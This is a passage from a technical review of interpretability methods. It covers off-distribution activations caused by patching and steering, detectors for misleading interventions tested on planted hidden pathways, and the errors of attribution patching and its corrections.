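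One of their own control results makes that hard to accept. When they removed the first circuit and left the rest of the model running, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give. Yet the rest of the model still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, those connections should have kept accuracy well above chance. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is set to zero. In the latter case, the search may have found connections that can perform the task under zero ablation but don't do so in the intact model.

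## Activations the model never produces and when they mislead

An intervention can put a network into a state that no ordinary input produces, and the network may then reach the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. The second IOI circuit that Chen, Jin and colleagues found may be an example, if its connections do the task only when everything else outputs zero. Zeros, averages and noise are the most obvious sources of off-distribution activations. Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise had pushed the model off-distribution when the Name Movers divided their attention almost evenly. Activations copied from real prompts can also put the network into a state it never normally reaches.

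An older form of the problem affects feature attribution, where researchers delete words or pixels from an input to see which ones a prediction depends on. The damaged input may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so the prediction can change just because the input is unfamiliar. Liu and Chen (2026) cite papers from 2019 and 2021 on this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, and they ran the largest test so far of whether researchers can detect its equivalent inside a network.

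### Real parts in unreal combinations

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a short proof that mixing two activations the model produces can create one it never produces. The proof covers patches that replace only some of an activation's coordinates, as when a researcher patches single neurons.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Take two of them, c + u and c + v, where u and v have length at most r. Copying the first coordinate of c + u into c + v gives c + (u₁, v₂), whose distance from the centre is

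√(u₁² + v₂²)

If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), both original points lie on the edge of the disc. The patched point (r, r) is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than any real activation.

The proof shows only that such pairs exist, not how common they are. If both points are drawn uniformly at random from the disc, about 9.5% of the mixtures fall outside it. Grant and colleagues also prove more generally that every possible swap stays inside a set of activations only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. The only convex sets (those without dents or holes) that meet this condition are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, where one neuron's value places no limit on any other's. Li and Janson observe that a neuron's value is usually predictable from the rest of its layer, which suggests that real activations don't fill a box.

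Replacing a component's whole activation with one from another prompt avoids mixing the two prompts within that vector, but the residual stream then combines it with activations from the original prompt. Even if a researcher replaces the entire residual stream at one token, later attention heads still read the other tokens' original activations. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that replacing the stream at every position of a layer removes the mixture. The model then gives the other prompt's output, so the experiment can't show which position mattered.

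If an activation counts as off-distribution whenever no prompt can produce it, almost any edit is off-distribution. A model with a limited context window can read only finitely many prompts, so its real activations are isolated points. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, studied activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They proved that, under mild assumptions about the model, steering with the difference between two average activations almost surely gives an activation that no prompt can produce. Even a vector built to match a real activation at one token almost surely fails to match one at the next.

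Under this result, a steered activation could be extremely close to a real one and still count as unreachable. When judging an experiment, how far the activation is from a real one and how later layers process the difference matter more than whether it is reachable.

### How far common interventions stray

Grant and colleagues measured the distance for three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two classes of prompt. They tested it in every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 100 contexts and four token positions.
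- A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The rewriting is approximate, so a model that runs on the reconstruction receives a slightly different activation. They used 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a subspace, a set of directions in activation space, that appears to hold one variable. The researcher patches only the part of the activation that lies in the subspace. They took 1,000 activations from an existing DAS experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters.

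Grant and colleagues compared the edited activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that turns one cloud of points into another. The baseline was the distance between natural activations and the natural activations the edits were meant to imitate. The distance exceeded this baseline for all three methods, even though mean-difference patching and DAS usually produce the intended behaviour. Grant and colleagues stress that this alone doesn't make the methods, or the conclusions drawn from them, wrong.

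Steering can change activations far more than they naturally change. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines whether steering recreates a model's natural activations. It reports steering vectors of length 210.80 and 20.22 in two settings where the median natural change in the activation was 2.74 and 0.78, so the vectors were about 77 and 26 times as long as the median. At natural length, steering had almost no effect.

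### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it lies in directions that later computation ignores. Suppose the next layer uses an activation only through the sum h₁ + h₂. Adding (1, −1) may create a pair of values that no prompt produces, but the sum and everything computed from it stay the same. More generally, if the next step multiplies the activation by W, any change v with Wv = 0 is harmless, because W(h + v) = Wh. Patching can also give a number an unusual size without affecting the output if later layers respond only to the number's sign.

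Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being made. In the example, the change doesn't affect a claim about the layer's output, but it would invalidate a claim about how much h₁ contributes, since h₁'s contribution has risen by 1 and h₂'s has fallen by 1.

A pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or group of components that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. If the pathway happens to produce the expected answer, the experiment appears to confirm a mechanism that the model doesn't use on those inputs.

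Something similar can happen even when every number is ordinary. In one of Grant and colleagues' constructed examples, the sign of y determines the decision:

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

On natural inputs, h₁ always equals h₂, so the two cancel and only h₃ and h₄ matter. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), for which y is −1, the same as for the second input. The patch makes h₂ look fully responsible for the change in output, even though h₂ has no influence on decisions on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

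In their main example, they add the mean difference between two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to an activation that feeds three ReLU units. Each class has two natural activations. The score is the sum of the units' outputs, and a positive score means class A.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
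| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus mean difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus mean difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the decision from B to A, so the output alone doesn't distinguish them. The first works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural activations. The second works through unit 1, which the network also uses for a natural class A input.

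Grant and colleagues suggest checking an edit by moving the edited activation to the nearest point between the two natural class A activations. For the first edit, this turns unit 3 off and returns the score to 0, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the effect. But the check also cancels the effect of the second edit, which never used unit 3. It moves both edited activations to the midpoint (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network doesn't classify as A even though it is the average class A activation. So the check can reject an edit that works through a natural unit.

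A divergence can also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a number that represents context. After the first edit, the network answers A when the context number is below 0.75 and C when it is above 0.75. No natural activation produces C when the number is below 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would think the edit was safe, and testing every context isn't feasible.

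### Training an intervention to stay close

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training called the counterfactual latent loss. For each patch, they look for natural activations that already have the combination of variable values the patch should create. The average of these is the target, t. If h is the patched activation, the penalty is

½ · ‖h − t‖² − ½ · cos(h, t)

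where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is lowest when h and t are the same. The total loss is the ordinary DAS loss plus this penalty multiplied by a weight that the researcher chooses.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, small weights on the loss reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. The team also tried a version of the loss that applies only to the directions DAS identifies as causal. On a small classifier with artificial data, training with this version alone reduced the distance along those directions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with or without it. The benefit was clearer when they trained on some classes and tested on others. Across 30 training runs, the distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. But the runs used three different combinations of losses, so some of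 this association may come from other differences between those combinations.

The penalty has several limits, most of which Grant and colleagues acknowledge. It reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and an activation close to natural ones can still activate a hidden pathway. It also requires natural examples with the right combination of values, which were so rare in the larger model's dataset that the team had to generate them. Averaging several examples is also risky because the network can treat the average differently from the examples themselves, as it does with the class A midpoint.

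Another option is to change the path of the intervention. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to natural activations and steers along it. This produced outputs closer to natural ones than steering in a straight line did.

### Planting pathways to test the detectors

Grant and colleagues did not settle how to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence. In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions used the wrong mechanism, so a detector can't be checked. Liu and Chen solved this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one of their two tasks, the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the other, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

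Each planted unit computes

a(x) = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP layer at the final token and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value that u · x reaches on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs zero on all of those prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged. It becomes active only when an intervention pushes x further along u than any of the prompts does.

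The researchers planted 24 units at a time and varied the pathway through which the units influenced the answer. Silent pathways write to the output through new units. Hijack pathways drive one existing neuron, and distributed pathways spread the same drive over 64. In-range pathways use 128 existing neurons and keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

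After each intervention, Liu and Chen repeated it with the planted pathways switched off. If a successful intervention then lost its effect on the decision, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, including whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches of various sizes and several forms of DAS.

They first tested whether distance at the patched site could identify the wrong-mechanism successes. The measures included the distance to the nearest natural activation and the local-PCA distance, which is how far the patched activation lies from a flat surface fitted through its 30 nearest natural activations. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher value than a randomly chosen genuine success, so 0.5 is chance.

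On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, and they never exceeded 0.62 on either task. Scores below 0.5 mean that the misleading successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a pathway favouring the expected answer can change the decision after a small, typical-looking change in activations, whereas genuine successes often need a larger one.

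Distance did better when the test included failed interventions and the question was whether a planted pathway supplied more than half of the decision margin. Local-PCA distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84 on this test. But distance failed on the successful interventions, which researchers use to support their claims about mechanisms.

### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen's own detector ignores the patched activation and looks at what happens after it:

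1. For each answer, run the model on natural prompts that lead to it. Record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Run the intervention and note which answer the model gives.
3. Run the intervention again, forcing every later neuron to stay within its range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the already corrected output of the earlier ones.
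4. Measure how much of the logit difference in favour of the answer disappears, and divide by the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts. If nothing disappears, the score is zero.

Suppose the intervention produces a logit difference of 5, clamping reduces it to 2, and the natural median is 4. The score is (5 − 2) / 4 = 0.75, which the researcher can calculate without knowing about any hidden pathway. A harmless divergence scores zero because it leaves the later neurons unchanged.

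Before clamping each layer, a variant designed for unnatural combinations moves the layer's activation onto a flat surface through the 30 nearest natural activations for the same answer. The table compares these tests with the alternatives by their lowest and highest average AUROC among successful interventions across the four models and two tasks.

| Detector | Silent, hijack and distributed pathways | In-range pathways |
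|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance at the site | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local-PCA distance at the site | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance at the site | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' algorithm | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Distance measured in later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

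Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an activation is relative to the natural spread in each direction. Grant and colleagues' algorithm isolates the unnatural part of a patched activation, adds it to other natural activations and checks whether the output changes. Measuring distance in later layers was often better than at the patched site, but unusual activity doesn't always affect the model's decision. Clamping probably scored higher because it removes that activity and measures the effect.

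The clamping scores for the first three kinds of pathway are an upper bound, because those pathways push individual neurons outside their range, which is exactly what the test checks for. For silent pathways, clamping nearly switches off the planted units, and Liu and Chen defined the correct label by switching those units off. They therefore treat these results as a sanity check.

In-range pathways are the harder test. Clamping alone scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Adding the projection raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on the Qwen agreement task. On the gender task, the combination reached only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2, close to chance. The 0.94 in the table comes from the agreement task in GPT-2, where only two configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score.

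The exact figures are also unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and some AUROCs changed by up to 0.21. The AUROC for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Clamping also scored lower, at 0.68–0.77 for the first three kinds of pathway, when the GPT-2 gender interventions were pooled instead of averaged over configurations. Local-PCA distance stayed below chance in both checks.

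### Whole-activation patches and optimised subspaces

Unlike a whole-activation patch, DAS searches for a direction that produces the desired answer, and the search can find a shortcut. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task in models with planted silent, hijack or distributed pathways, those pathways dominated 81–100% of its successes. On the agreement task, which has a stronger natural signal, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. They don't report this share for whole-activation patches.

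Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example in which patching part of an activation changes the output, although patching all of it doesn't. Switching prompts changes the activation by (1, 0), and the output depends only on the second coordinate. Patching the whole activation has no effect because the second coordinate stays the same. Patching only along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 adds just the part of the change that lies along that direction, which is (½, ½). This raises the second coordinate by ½, so the output changes.

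The remaining part of the change is (½, −½), which would move the output back by the same amount. Patching the whole activation includes both parts, so their effects cancel. Searching for the largest effect tends to select the first part without the second.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrated this illusion on IOI in 2023. It found a direction in an MLP layer that combined two components. One distinguished the prompts but had no effect on later layers, and the other affected later layers but normally varied much less between prompts. Patching along this direction used the first component to activate the second. The illusion also appeared with 100-dimensional subspaces. Liu and Chen note that other researchers dispute how often this happens in practice.

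Tanyel and Ayvaz compared learned directions with whole-activation patches at 18,221 sites in six models with up to 1 billion parameters. Each site was a token region at one layer. DAS trained in the usual way, to make the other prompt's answer more probable, had a significantly larger effect than whole-activation patching at 16,489 sites. At 4,300 sites, it changed the output although whole-activation patching had no significant positive effect, even when combined with patching another region. Most of those effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of switching the whole prompt.

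Much of the excess comes from the training objective. At the last state before the output, patching the whole activation has the same effect as switching the prompt. Across fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, DAS trained with its usual objective gave a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of switching the prompt, starting from the same initial directions, the median deviation was 3%. A larger effect from a learned direction is therefore poor evidence that the direction isolates a concept better. It also doesn't prove that a hidden pathway is involved, because geometry alone can produce the excess.

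Liu and Chen also tested DAS when it couldn't use most of the genuine signal. They excluded the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions in which the site's activations varied most. On the GPT-2 gender task with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, this restricted DAS still succeeded on 12–26% of examples, and the planted pathways dominated every success. A researcher who didn't know about the pathways could have concluded that the gender signal extended into the remaining directions.

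Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers helped ordinary DAS in GPT-2, the only model on which Liu and Chen tried it. The planted pathways went from dominating nearly all gender successes to dominating under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't fix restricted DAS, where the pathways still dominated 92–100% of the remaining successes. These figures again exclude in-range pathways.

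### Unmodified models

Planted pathways don't show how often such pathways occur naturally, so Liu and Chen ran the same interventions on the original models. They counted the successes with a clamping score above 1, which means that clamping removed more than a typical natural logit difference. They also added IOI as a third task in three of the four models.

In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions passed this threshold, with the highest share coming from DAS. No successes from whole-activation patches passed it in any model or task, including Qwen. Distance at the patched site correlated only weakly with the clamping score, with average rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.21.

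The figures may be low because later layers correct unusual activations. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that natural activations lie in separate basins, and proposes that successive layers pull a perturbed activation back into one of them. Many small divergences would then be harmless even if the next layer reads them.

The exception was restricted DAS in Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen excluded only one or four of the main directions, about 30% of its successes on the agreement task passed the threshold (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as did 12–14% on the gender task. All of these cases occurred at the final token and involved normally active neurons that had moved outside their usual range. With 32 directions excluded, only 2 of 55 agreement successes passed.

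Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't confirm that the model used the wrong mechanism. Later layers may respond to clamping itself, which would distort the score. Restricted DAS doesn't always produce this pattern. In Pythia-6.9B with one main direction excluded, it succeeded on 24–33% of examples depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes passed the threshold. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions in that model.

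The low figures don't rule out hidden pathways that keep activations in range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through silent, hijack and distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. If natural hidden pathways mostly consist of unusual combinations of ordinary values, as in the example where h₁ and h₂ cancel, this check would miss nearly all of them.

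The check also clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, so it doesn't cover pathways through attention or at other tokens. In the two largest models, it covers only about every second layer after the site. Tanyel and Ayvaz's results suggest that leaving out attention is a serious gap for DAS. When they held the attention patterns fixed after the patched site, 58% of DAS's summed excess over whole-activation patches disappeared, while whole-activation patches kept 90% of their summed effect. Changed attention could still push later neurons out of range, where clamping would detect it, but nobody has tested how often this happens.

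These results support more confidence in whole-activation patches than in optimised subspaces, at least on simple tasks with two answers in models of up to 7 billion parameters. But they concern only hidden pathways, and a whole-activation patch still includes interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the two activations. If a researcher only wants to show that a direction can control the model's behaviour, it may not matter whether the model normally uses the same pathway.

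### A library that flags patches by distance

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library estimates the natural distribution of each component's activations and flags any patch whose Mahalanobis distance from that distribution is above 2. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if the patch changes the score by at least 10% of the original difference between the two answers, and harmless otherwise.

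Liu and Chen's results count against the first step. Among successful interventions, Mahalanobis distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82 depending on the model, task and pathway, so a low distance doesn't guarantee that the mechanism is genuine. The threshold also looks far too low for activations with thousands of coordinates. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of natural activations equals the number of dimensions. One of the models Nadaf tested has 4,096 dimensions, so an ordinary activation has a distance of about 64, and the threshold would flag nearly every activation unless the code rescales the distance.

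The second step doesn't separate misleading patches from important ones. Patching a component that the model relies on should have a large effect, so if the library has flagged that patch, it will label the patch pernicious. The library also reports a reliability score, 1 minus the share of components with this label, which can fall just because many components matter. Nadaf describes the check as a partial mitigation and reports no test of it on interventions whose mechanism is known.

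## How far attribution patching departs from exact patching

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on a 1,024-token prompt. That is too many to patch one at a time, but attribution patching can estimate all their effects from one gradient. Circuit searches with EAP-IG and RelP rely on related estimates, so errors in those estimates can change which components a circuit includes.

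### How the estimate works

Write m(a) for the metric as a function of one component's activation a, with the prompt fixed and all later components free to respond. Patching replaces a with a′, the activation from the other run:

exact effect = m(a′) − m(a)

estimated effect = ∇m(a) · (a′ − a)

The gradient ∇m(a) gives the rate at which the metric changes as each number in the activation increases. Attribution patching multiplies each rate by the change that patching would make to that number, then adds up the products. This estimate is exact if the metric is linear in the activation.

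Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* why the method takes little compute. Two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives every gradient. The rest is multiplication and addition. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster than exact patching for every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Nanda recommends using it for exploration, then applying exact patching to the highest-scoring components.

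The gradient comes from the run that receives the patch, which is the corrupted run for denoising and the clean run for noising. Estimates for the heads in a layer always add up to the estimate for the whole layer, but exact effects don't add up this way when components interact.

### A gradient near zero and a large effect

Suppose an attention head gives a token a score s and all the other scores stay fixed. The softmax then reduces to a sigmoid, and the token's attention weight is the sigmoid of s. Suppose also that the logit difference is 3 times this weight. The table compares the exact effect of changing s with the attribution patching estimate.

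| Change in score | Change in attention weight | Exact effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 → 2 | 0.002 → 0.881 | 2.63 | 0.06 |
| 2 → −6 | 0.881 → 0.002 | −2.63 | −2.52 |
| 0 → 8 | 0.500 → 1.000 | 1.50 | 6.00 |

In the first row, the sigmoid is almost flat at the starting point, with a slope of 0.0025, so the estimate is 3 × 0.0025 × 8 = 0.06, about 45 times too small. A researcher relying on this estimate would probably dismiss a component that accounts for most of the behaviour. The second row reverses the patch and starts where the curve is steeper, which happens to give an accurate estimate. The direction of patching can therefore decide whether the approximation works, even in a model with only one component. The third row starts at the steepest point, and its estimate is four times too large.

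Rescaling before each layer causes a different error. Suppose a patch replaces the residual stream (1, 0) with (0, 1), and the next step divides the vector by its length. The new vector already has length 1, so the correct result is (0, 1). The gradient is zero along the original direction, because lengthening or shortening a vector doesn't change its rescaled version. The linear estimate is therefore (1, 1), which still contains all of the original vector.

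This fits Nanda's results on IOI in GPT-2 small, where the estimates were good for the outputs of heads and most layers but bad for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. One remedy is to hold the divisor fixed when computing the gradient, which gives the correct (0, 1) in the example. In a simplified model, Kramár and colleagues found that this helps when the two activations point in very different directions but often increases the error when they are close.

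### Weak estimates that still found circuits

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to connections instead of components, a method they call edge attribution patching (EAP). They ranked every connection by the size of its estimated effect, kept the highest-ranked ones, and compared the ranking with the published circuits for IOI, greater-than and the docstring task. EAP separated the circuits' connections from the others better than ACDC on two of the three tasks, even though ACDC measures effects exactly. On the third, ACDC did better when it used KL divergence.

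Syed and colleagues then checked the estimates against exact patching on the docstring task, where the model is small enough to patch every connection. The two agreed only weakly, with an R² of 0.27, so a straight line through the estimates explained 27% of the variation in the exact effects. The slope of the line was 0.531, so the estimates were typically about twice as large as the exact effects. For the worst outliers, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, as in the third row of the table above.

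Inaccurate scores can still give a useful ranking. Suppose four connections have exact effects of 2, 1, 0.1 and 0, and estimated effects of 1, 6, 0.2 and 0. The R² is only 0.09, but any cut-off between 0.2 and 1 selects the two connections with the largest exact effects. Something similar happened in IOI, where only six connections outside the published circuit had a score above 0.25 or below −0.25.

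The benchmark measures agreement with circuits that people found by hand, not agreement with exact patching. ACDC can miss parts of those circuits, such as one input to an OR gate, no matter how accurate its measurements are. Syed and colleagues got better results on the docstring task by using EAP to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest.

KL divergence from the clean run does not work as a metric for edge attribution patching (EAP). It is zero at the clean run and can't be negative, so the clean run is a minimum, where every gradient is zero. EAP would therefore estimate an effect of zero for every connection. Exact patching does not have this problem.

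### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Kramár and colleagues studied the important components that attribution patching misses. They assumed that a researcher would check the highest estimates with exact patching, which removes false positives but can't recover important components with low estimates. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, they found two common causes of these misses.

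The first is saturated attention, as in the first row of the sigmoid table. It mainly affects a head's queries and keys, the vectors whose products give the attention scores. Kramár and colleagues fix it by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after them. In the example, the weight changes by 0.878 and the gradient with respect to the weight is 3, so the estimate becomes 2.63, which is correct. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

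The second cause is cancellation between paths. Suppose a component adds 5 to the metric directly but lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value. GradDrop addresses this by recomputing the estimates once for every layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averaging their absolute values.

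In a model with 12 layers, dropping the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 5. Dropping the component's own layer leaves 0, and dropping any of the other ten leaves 0.05. GradDrop divides the total by one less than the number of layers, which gives 5.5 / 11 = 0.5. The exact match is a coincidence, but the component no longer looks negligible. GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half that computation if the passes share intermediate results.

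The evidence suggests, but doesn't establish, that cancellation causes these misses. Of the three most serious misses that GradDrop corrected in one experiment, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. The problem also depended on the prompt, and GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts.

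AtP\*, which combines both fixes, found the most important components with fewer passes than any alternative that didn't use gradients. Kramár and colleagues evaluated how well it ranked components, but not how accurately it estimated the size of their effects. They tested individual neurons and parts of attention heads, and suspect the method works less well for whole layers.

They also propose a way to limit how large a missed effect could be:

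1. Set aside the components with the highest estimates, for instance the top 1,024.
2. Patch random subsets of the rest many times, including each component with a small probability p, such as 1%.
3. For each component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of those with it.
4. Use a statistical test to find a size that none of the remaining effects is likely to exceed, at a confidence level of 99%, for example.

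The test assumes that effects roughly add up. If components interact in pairs, the average difference in step 3 is the component's own effect plus p times the sum of its interactions. When p is 1%, a component with an effect of 0.1 and interactions that sum to −8 would appear to have an effect of 0.02. The bound is therefore least reliable for components whose importance depends on many others.

### Integrated gradients and other ways to change the gradient

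Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the starting point with the average slope between a and a′. Multiplying this average by the distance between them gives the exact effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In the first row of the sigmoid table, the average slope is 0.110, while the slope at the starting point is 0.0025. In practice, researchers average the gradient over a limited number of points, so the result is approximate.

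To estimate isolated effects, integrated gradients takes more compute than exact patching, because it needs a forward and a backward pass for each component at each point, while exact patching needs only one forward pass per component. EAP-IG needs far fewer passes because it moves all activations together from one run's values to the other's, so a handful of passes covers every connection. But Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, point out that each score then includes a component's interactions with the other components, rather than measuring its isolated effect.

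If an output is the product of a and b, and both are 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, then denoising a alone has an effect of 0, while noising it alone lowers the output by 1. EAP-IG instead averages the gradient as a and b rise together steadily from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to a equals b, which averages 0.5 along this path, so a gets a score of 0.5, and by symmetry so does b. This score matches neither exact effect, though it may be a reasonable way to divide the credit. Separately, Méloux and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits were unstable when the prompts changed.

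RelP and GIM keep compute low by changing the backward pass. RelP replaces gradients with coefficients from rules for passing importance back through the network. GIM alters the gradient of the attention softmax to correct an underestimate that arises when attention shifts between tokens. Zhang and Wang found that, on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error over all attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, and AtP\* reduced it to 2.9%. But when they scored only the five most important heads, GIM was significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task.

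### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang's own method adds the largest term that the linear estimate leaves out. With δ = a′ − a, the error is:

exact effect − estimated effect = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's activation. The first term measures how much the metric curves along the path of the patch, and the remainder depends on how the curvature changes.

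In the earlier example, where the stream is z and the output is z², the correction makes the estimate exact. Restoring the component in the corrupted run moves z from 1 to 3, so the exact effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at z = 1 is 2, so the uncorrected estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the correction adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the estimate to 8.

Zhang and Wang found that the curvature can't be obtained from the component alone, for example from a neuron's activation function. The curvature of the whole network differed from the neuron's own by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore calculated Hδ, a Hessian-vector product, by differentiating the gradient a second time through the rest of the network. This avoids constructing the full matrix H.

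The correction can also make an estimate worse if the curvature changes along the way. To prevent this, the multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps, recalculates the slope and curvature at the start of each, and adds up the results. If the curvature changes smoothly, doubling the number of steps reduces the limit on the error to a quarter. Applied to the sigmoid example, the two versions give:

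| Change in score | Exact effect | Estimate | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 → 2 | 2.63 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 2.76 |
| 2 → −6 | −2.63 | −2.52 | −10.20 | −2.72 |
| 0 → 8 | 1.50 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 1.57 |

One step barely improves the estimate in the first row and turns a good estimate into a bad one in the second. It doesn't change the estimate in the third row, because the sigmoid has no curvature at zero. With five steps, the estimate is within about 5% of the exact effect in every row.

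### Results for attention heads

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, using the log probability of the correct token as the metric. For IOI they swapped the names, and for the other tasks they replaced one token with a random one. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. They used ten points per head for integrated gradients, which required too much compute for the largest models.

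| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
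| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – |

Five steps removed most of the error on IOI in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, one step more than doubled the error, much as in the second row of the sigmoid example, and five steps brought it slightly below its starting value. On factual recall, no version helped much. Model size doesn't explain the difference between tasks, because Llama-3.1-8B had one of the best results on IOI and one of the worst on factual recall. The tasks also used different corruptions, so we can't tell from the table whether the factual recall task or the random-token corruption made estimation harder.

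Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but on IOI in Pythia-410M, its error was 17.26% with ten points and 18.47% with 35. Curvature alone doesn't easily explain why the error persists with smaller steps. The metric may bend too sharply for 35 points to capture, or the estimates and the exact measurements may have changed the model in slightly different ways.

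Over all heads, the median error of ordinary attribution patching was between 4% and 7% in four models, and one correction step reduced it to about 1%. The median understates the error for important heads, which was much larger.

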